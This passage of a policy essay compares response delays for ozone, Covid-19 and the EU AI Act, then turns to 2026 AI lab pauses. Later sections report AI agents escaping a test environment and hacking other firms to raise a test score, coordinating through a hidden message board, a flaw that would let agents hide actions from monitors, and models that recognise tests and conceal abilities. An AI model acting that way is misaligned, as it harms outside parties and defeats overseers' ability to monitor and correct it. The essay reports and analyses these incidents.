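The autumn of 2020 is the clearest example of delay. On 21 September the government's scientific advisers proposed a short lockdown to interrupt the growth of infections. The national lockdown began 45 days later, on 5 November. Owl's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reprints the Inquiry's conclusion that local restrictions that autumn came too late, ended too soon or were too weak. The Inquiry also found that none of the UK's four governments had planned how to leave the first lockdown or had thought enough about a second wave. It called the summer reopening "unwise", according to Social Care Today's *covid inquiry 23000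 lives lost due to late covid lockdown* (2025).

But ministers had the advice in September and chose not to follow it, largely because of the economic cost. Part of the 45-day delay therefore came from disagreement about how much economic damage to accept for fewer infections, and better statistics would not have shortened that part. In Pei and colleagues' simulations of reopening, a slower reaction to rising infections led to a stronger rebound.

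The third lockdown was due in large part to Alpha, a new variant that emerged in south-east England in autumn 2020 and spread roughly one and a half times as easily as the older virus. Restrictions that kept the older virus to an average of 0.9 new infections per infected person would have shrunk the epidemic. With Alpha, the same restrictions would have allowed about 1.35, so cases would have grown even if the government had reacted instantly.

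Vaccines explain most of the later loosening. In July 2021 the government lifted nearly all remaining rules in England while the UK was recording about 50,000 cases a day. In January, when case numbers were similar, more than 1,000 people were dying each day, compared with fewer than 100 in July. The government had changed its target because each infection now did less harm, so the rise in cases that summer does not show that it had forgotten the delay.

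The reopening of 2021 also suggests that officials had learned to allow for the delayed effects of earlier steps. In 2020 they reopened in stages on 1 June, 15 June and 4 July, two to three weeks apart, so each step came before the effects of the previous one had fully shown up in hospital figures. In 2021 they left at least five weeks between steps, four to see the effect and one to give notice. They postponed the last step by four weeks when another variant, Delta, began to spread.

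### The two cases compared

| | Ozone | Covid-19 in England, early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 14 to 17 years, for the main CFCs in the mid-1980s | About 3 days |
| From first warning to binding rules | 15 years, about one doubling | 52 days from the first confirmed cases, up to 17 doublings |
| Evidence when governments acted | Laboratory chemistry, models, and a hole nobody had explained | Counts of cases and deaths that were one to three weeks old, and reports from China and Italy |
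| Time for the stock to halve after action | Decades | Two to three weeks |
| Cost of keeping the response in place | Low once substitutes existed | High for as long as it lasted |

The British government reacted to Covid-19 about a hundred times faster than the world reacted to CFCs when measured in calendar time, but much more slowly when measured in doubling times.

CFCs also don't multiply the way infections do, so countries could stop the growth in CFCs by ending production, and once they had substitutes they had no reason to start again. Ozone depletion therefore overshot once and is slowly reversing. Covid-19 came in waves because each infection could cause more, and each lockdown was so disruptive that governments had to lift it while most people could still catch the virus.

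Acting on a wrong forecast would also have had different consequences in the two cases. Countries that banned CFC sprays would have paid for new spray cans if Molina and Rowland had been wrong. If a government had locked down in February 2020 and the virus had then faded, millions of people would have lost schooling and income for nothing, and might have ignored the next warning. Milder measures, such as asking people with symptoms to stay at home, would have done much less harm in a false alarm, but they could only have worked while there were still few infections.

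## The EU AI Act: how long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act is the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and its last duties will start to apply in August 2028. The ozone negotiators worked on a similar timescale, but common measures of AI ability double in months, whereas the main CFCs took more than a decade.

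The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the mass collection of faces from the internet for recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or decides on loans, are legal, but suppliers must meet requirements, including ones on data quality and human oversight. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers must document how they trained these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and reduce them.

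### The timetable and the models

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

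| Date | Step | Leading model around then | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 | 9 seconds |
| December 2023 | Parliament and national governments reach a political deal | GPT-4 | 5 to 9 minutes |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 minutes |
| February 2025 | First eight bans apply | o1 | 39 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
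| November 2025 | Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| August 2026 | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | Claude Mythos Preview (tested in May) | Probably 16 hours or more |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply | | |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside products apply | | |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, gives most of the dates. The law firm Cooley gives the date of entry into force. The time horizons for models up to o1 come from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

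In 2021, GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs but only very short programs. By the time of the political deal, GPT-4 was passing professional exams. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) stated that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

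Estimates of the longest horizons are rough. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks to estimate this more precisely, and in May 2026 it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The four parts of the delay

The response delay for high-risk systems can be measured from February 2020, when the Commission set out the problem in a white paper. For general-purpose models, a reasonable starting point is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

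| Part | Stand-alone high-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 14 months, to the 2021 proposal | 6 months, to the Parliament's position of June 2023 |
| Deciding | 39 months, to entry into force | 14 months, to entry into force |
| Carrying out | 40 months, to December 2027 (24 in the original plan) | 12 months, to the start of the duties |
| Taking effect | Unknown | 12 months, to the first possible fines |
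| Total | At least 93 months | 44 months |

The starting dates are debatable. GPT-3 had already shown in 2020 that a single model could do many tasks, and counting from its publication would add 30 months to the second column.

Most of the time spent deciding on the Act went to negotiation. National governments settled their common position in December 2022, and the Parliament settled its own in June 2023. The two took another six months to agree with each other, and about seven more to vote, check the wording and publish the text in 24 languages.

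ChatGPT came out while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their intended use, and a model like GPT-4 has no single intended use, so the Parliament and the governments wrote a new chapter for general-purpose models. They could add it to a bill already under way, which is probably the main reason the general-purpose rules took half as long as the high-risk ones. If ChatGPT had come out a year after the deal, the EU would have needed a new proposal.

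The Commission also tried to save time by asking the European standards bodies in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, to write the technical standards for high-risk systems. That was sensible, but the standards bodies did not finish on time.

Dangers may take longer to notice, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability until after release. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because evidence about risks appears slowly while the models improve quickly. Acting early can lock in rules that don't work, and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. The Act did some of each, since the Commission designed its high-risk rules before ChatGPT's release and the duties on general-purpose models took effect almost three years after it.

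### Duties on the way

Duties that legislators have adopted but that nobody has to obey yet are in the supply line, like beer that has been ordered but not delivered. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, nearly all of it was in the supply line. In December 2026, all the high-risk duties are still there, as are the duties on general-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025, whose developers have until August 2027 to comply.

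People who ignore this supply line make the beer-game mistake. They see harm from AI today, conclude that the Act has failed, and ask for a second law before the first has had any effect. Counting the supply line in full is the best policy in the game, but it can mislead a government, because a legislature can cancel or weaken a duty before it applies, whereas every case of beer eventually arrives. Anyone who planned in 2024 on the high-risk duties applying in August 2026 was wrong by sixteen months.

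A law that has not yet taken effect also differs from beer in transit because companies can comply early. Some of the law's effect then comes before the deadline, as long as companies believe the deadline will hold. Companies that had hired compliance staff for the August 2026 deadline spent the money sooner than they needed to, and may wait longer next time.

Even after a duty takes effect, it reaches existing systems slowly. Suppliers of high-risk systems already on the market generally don't have to comply unless they significantly change the design. The law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarified which systems qualify for this exemption. Old hiring software will therefore remain outside the rules until companies replace it, so the share of systems that comply should rise over years.

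### How fast the models improve

In an update to its method, METR (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but growth has been faster recently. Cotra wrote in March 2026 that she already thought her forecast of a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar change in the best score on its index, which combines many tests. That score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

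The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, but this possible bias remains untested.

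Over the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and the first possible fines, the overshoot factor (growth during the delay) is about 78 if the doubling time is seven months and about 2,000 if it is four. Measured time horizons rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to at least 16 hours. That is a factor of at least 1,600, so the four-month doubling time fits this period better.

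The doubling time may now be shrinking further. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They found that Anthropic's scores on an index like Epoch AI's had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

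Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR also saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This would be a reinforcing loop, in which better models help researchers build better models. If growth in time horizons speeds up by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from four months to two.

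The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models are less tuned to the tests than others. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

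### Why 2,000 times is not 2,000 times the harm

The overshoot factor works well for quantities like infections, because twice as many infections cause roughly twice as many deaths. Time horizons don't have this property.

Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units like those of a thermometer. Scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

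Harm also depends on particular thresholds. Suppose a kind of cyberattack takes an expert 40 hours of work. The time horizon grew 120-fold, from 9 seconds in 2021 to 18 minutes in 2024, but the risk that a model could carry out the attack alone barely changed. Doubling the time horizon from 20 hours to 40 would change that risk a great deal. Other harms don't require a long time horizon. Software that rejects job applicants because of their sex does harm even if its time horizon is negligible.

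The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. METR chose software problems with clear instructions and solutions that a computer can mark, and it notes that models do worse when people judge the whole result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from such tests with data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. The projected horizons at 80 per cent success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. With a four-month doubling time, those gaps correspond to about 20 months of progress. Naam reports that the gap is widening, so it may not be just a fixed lag.

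METR has begun to test models on much longer and more open-ended tasks in addition to the usual ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

So the factor of 2,000 mostly shows how far the models had moved from the ones legislators had in mind when they started, not that the Act came too late by that amount. The limit of 1.44 doubling times, here six to ten months, applies only if the law tries to control the quantity that is doubling. The Act tries to limit harm, not the growth of time horizons, and nobody has measured a doubling time for harm.

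### The case for slow adoption

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. They argue that a model affects the economy only once people and organisations use it for real work, and that this depends on how fast firms retrain staff, rearrange jobs and satisfy safety rules. Factories took around forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around them. If AI spreads as slowly, a law that takes seven years may still arrive before AI's full economic effects.

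The best evidence for their view is the gap Naam describes between tests and work. Kapoor also told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised models do badly on open-ended tasks.

Adoption data are less favourable to them. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that people have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Counting users can't settle the question, since weekly use might mean one request for a recipe. The number of users also can't keep doubling, because fewer than four doublings from 700 million would include everyone on Earth.

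Revenue is a better measure of serious use, since companies rarely pay more each year for something they don't use. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Revenue therefore doubled about every 7, 5 and 4 months, close to the doubling times for time horizons, so by this measure adoption has not lagged far behind ability.

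Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the total was still small compared with the economy, and that a few enthusiastic industries, especially software, can produce rapid early growth. The objection is fair, because fast growth in one sector shows little about hospitals and courts. Todd also notes that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so part of the total's acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share.

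The Act covers both risks that depend on institutions adopting AI and risks that don't. Its high-risk list mostly concerns institutions such as schools, employers, banks and border authorities, where slow adoption is plausible and a few extra years of delay may do little harm. Hiring software is an exception, because a company can buy it and sort thousands of applications the same week. The duties on general-purpose models address risks that don't depend on institutions. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to states already use AI in cyberattacks. Several companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. For these risks, the relevant delay is the time between a capable model's release and its first misuse, which may be days.

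### What the EU can change quickly

The Act can also be adjusted without the full legislative process. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes it as hard to amend but with several built-in means of change. The Commission can alter some provisions itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months, which they can extend by another three. Technical standards and a code of practice fill in the details. The table shows how much time horizons grow during each of these processes.

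| Route | Time | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, objection period only | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| The 2026 amendment, from proposal to force | 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| The original Act, from proposal to force | 39 months | 48 times | 860 times |
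| First standard for high-risk systems | 41 months | 58 times | 1,200 times |

The code of practice has worked best. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties applied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the code is legally weaker than an official standard, because only companies that follow a standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models.

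The standards for high-risk systems have been the slowest part. The standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. Committees of experts, many from the companies concerned, have to agree on the text, and nobody can order them to agree faster.

The compute threshold is the closest thing in the Act to an advance trigger. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect society as a whole, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold, which almost eliminates the delay in noticing such models. The notice can come before training ends and well before anyone observes harm.

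The threshold becomes outdated in two ways, however. Kolt and colleagues write that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the largest models would use 40 to 70 times as much in August 2026 as at the time of the deal. A fixed threshold would then catch more models every year, including many that are far behind the best. Meanwhile, developers have learned to train capable models with less computing power. By outside estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 in early 2025, with less than half the threshold amount. Models also improve when they spend more computing power on answering, which doesn't count towards the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, but the growth in training calls for a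 higher threshold, while the improvement of models below it calls for a lower one.

Kolt and colleagues notice that all these arrangements specify who may change what, but not what information should prompt a change. It is unclear, for example, what the Commission would have to learn before it added a use to the high-risk list. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything, but it does leave the timing to political judgement. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's regular scientific reports make it harder for governments to put off a decision.

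### The postponement

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament approved it in a final vote on 16 June 2026, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). National governments approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Without the amendment, the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied six days later.

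The official reason for the delay is that the standards were missing. Companies would have had to meet general requirements without an agreed way to show that they did, and many countries had not set up the authorities to check compliance. This was a real problem, but the EU created it by setting a compliance deadline that depended on work it did not control.

The amendment also tightened some rules. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), it banned AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent. It also halved, to three months, the extra time that suppliers of existing systems had to start labelling AI-generated content. Both changes took effect on 2 December 2026, less than 13 months after the Commission's proposal. Legislators can evidently act in about a year when they agree on the harm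 and can state the rule in a sentence.

Critics disagree about what was wrong with the postponement. Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights see the wider package as a retreat, under industry pressure, from protecting people's rights. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the Act overregulates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels only gained more time. She argues that the requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that companies will face the same ones in December 2027.

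The record supports Raposo's point about time more than her view of the requirements, which no company has yet had to meet. Legislators changed the high-risk rules before seeing any of their effects, having learned only that the EU was not ready, so the postponement is not the kind of correction that follows an overreaction in the beer game.

Whether the extra time helps depends on whether the standards bodies finish their work. The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with the present dates as the latest possible. The Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around. But with fixed dates, if the standards are late a third time, the EU will again have to choose between enforcing rules that companies can't easily show they follow and passing another amendment. The last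 amendment took eight months, so the Commission would have to propose a new one by about April 2027.

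## The 2026 pauses and proposals to pace AI

The EU took eight months to postpone the high-risk duties in its AI Act. An AI company can change its plans much faster. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most advanced models after security failures. Companies and governments also began to discuss slowing AI development, which would give every response to AI more time to take effect.

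### From July to November

In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through tasks by themselves) escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing them and reached the internet. To score higher on a cybersecurity test, they hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at least one other firm, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

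According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately stopping research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restarted the work one job at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

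A separate warning came on 7 August. OpenAI could not rule out from its tests that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety policy required it to slow work on such a model until it had the right safeguards.

In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

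On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

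Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

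| Response | Trigger | Time to action | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops risky research runs, July | Agents hack other companies | Immediate, by OpenAI's account | Each job restarts only under stricter isolation |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, 7 August | Tests cannot rule out critical hacking ability | Same day | Work stops unless it meets a stricter security standard |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September | A model reaches the internet | Under three weeks | Training continues without internet access |
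| White House accord, 29 September | Possibly the summer's incidents | 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and 163 and 194 days to the deadlines | Safety teams, auditors and standards, if companies keep their promises |
| Anthropic's statement, 10 November | An expected speed-up in research | Before Anthropic had observed it | 20 days later, Anthropic announced a short wait before new models help with research |

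### Which parts of the delay got shorter

OpenAI's new rules mostly shorten the time it takes to make a decision and carry it out. Under the August rules, the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity, even without proof that something is wrong. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

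These limits are short for a ministry, but a computer program can do a lot within them. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in the hour that the August rules allow.

In the July incident, OpenAI took far longer than an hour to notice what its agents were doing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that staff did not know about. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It has since extended the monitoring, which takes about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use.

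Stopping quickly helps only if monitoring detects the problem. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired the flaws affecting its safeguards, but as of October they had not yet checked the repairs.

The September pause also revealed a delay outside OpenAI. OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. The correction stayed in the supply line, finished but not in use, for about eight months.

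The pauses did little to slow the growth of AI abilities. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after the warning, and that customers used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If abilities double every four months, they grow by about a fifth in five weeks. The pauses did give OpenAI time to repair its defences, which was their stated purpose.

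### Acting on a forecast or a doubt

The slowdown on Astra shows how an advance trigger can work in AI. OpenAI acted before anyone had used Astra to cause harm, because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic's threshold goes further, since an expectation alone is enough to meet it. Such triggers avoid much of the delay caused by arguing over whether the evidence is conclusive.

The trigger will also cause false alarms. If Astra was less dangerous than OpenAI feared, the company delayed its research unnecessarily. The harm from that delay was modest and temporary, unlike the harm from a mistaken lockdown. But as models improve, it becomes harder to rule out dangerous abilities. If the trigger goes off for every new model, it becomes a permanent rule, and the company may be tempted to weaken it.

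OpenAI has moved towards such a rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments for safety like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make equally rigorous ones for AI.

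Governments could set triggers too. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend tying these triggers to observable developments. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

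The software trigger, a time horizon of two working weeks, is hard to use because it lies well beyond the range in which METR's figures are reliable. Two working weeks is 80 hours, five times the 16-hour time horizon that METR measured in May 2026. If time horizons double every four months, models would reach 80 hours within about nine months, by early 2027.

Signs that a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, are weaker still. In August Anthropic said it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its safeguards prevent behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's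 evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

A trigger that relies on those methods could therefore fail to activate when it should. Tests of ability are a better basis because a tester can at least see whether a model completes a task, though a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

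### Slowing the growth

The alternative to responding faster is to slow the growth itself. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, so it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the aim, and argues that companies and governments will be too late if they wait to build such tools until they need them.

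In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must start improving their models more slowly now so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for the most advanced AI companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with roughly the access that employees have, and would let the government block dangerous training.

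The law would also make a company wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei calls this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", comparing it to the rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

The equation for a gap that grows by itself gives a rough idea of what a wait would buy. Suppose that all progress comes from using the best available model in research. With a wait of w months, researchers use the best model from w months ago. If a regulator responds with strength k to a reading τ months old, the ability g changes at the speed

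g'(t) = a·g(t−w) − k·g(t−τ).

The wait Amodei proposes, of length w, raises the longest workable response delay from 1/a, or 1.44 doubling times, to 1/a + w. Each month of waiting gives the regulator one more month to respond.

| Wait | If abilities double every 4 months: new doubling time | Longest workable response delay | If they double every 2 months: new doubling time | Longest workable response delay |
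|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 5.8 months | 2.0 months | 2.9 months |
| 14 days | 4.3 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 days | 5.2 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 90 days | 5.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

If abilities double every four months, an eight-month process like the EU's amendment is too slow without a wait. A 90-day wait makes it just fast enough, though only a narrow range of response strengths would work. If abilities double every two months, the process is too slow in every row of the table.

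These figures overstate the benefit of the wait, because it does not slow the progress companies make by buying more chips or through ideas that people have without AI's help. The limit on the response delay also matters only for laws that try to control AI abilities, and the AI Act is not one of them.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has a more detailed simulation. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses it to estimate the effect of a waiting period that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same simulation to estimate when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive.

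| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The two analyses agree, but this is weak support because both rely on the same simulation, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In September Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "even an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not.

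Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the simulation slightly understates the effect. The company's other research continues, and the choice of which work to pause seems to matter more than the length of the pause.

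A longer wait would do more. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. In the simple equation, that would lengthen a four-month doubling time to 8.4 months and let a regulator take up to 14.8 months to respond.

A fixed waiting period does not depend on anyone detecting a danger, so it avoids part of the problem with weak signals, though someone still has to decide which models it covers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, 10 at first and perhaps 90 later. The rule would cover any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an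 emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one version, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

Her plan would let the company keep training during the wait. She argues that blocking training too would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The company would also build up improvements in its methods during the wait, and could apply them all at once afterwards.

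### Adaptation buffers

Pauses and waits change when a new ability first appears, but for misuse, the point at which many people can get it often matters more. In her 2025 essay "Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse", Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between these two points an adaptation buffer. She argues that governments can rarely stop an ability from spreading and should use the buffer to prepare for it.

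The first company to build a model with a given ability therefore gives everyone else a warning. A good response has to take effect before the buffer ends. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models with published weights trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months. A software company can fix a known flaw in three months, but the correction to Brotli took longer to reach users. Governments can't develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly, and the White House accord's deadlines fall more than five months after OpenAI's disclosure.

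Companies can lengthen the buffer by releasing a model to selected partners first, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so that the partners can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. A pause by one company may shorten the buffer. If the leading developer stops for two months and its rivals do not, its lead will be up to two months shorter when the new ability appears. But if the rivals depend on copying the leader, they will slow down too, and the buffer will stay much the same.

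### Who keeps to a slowdown

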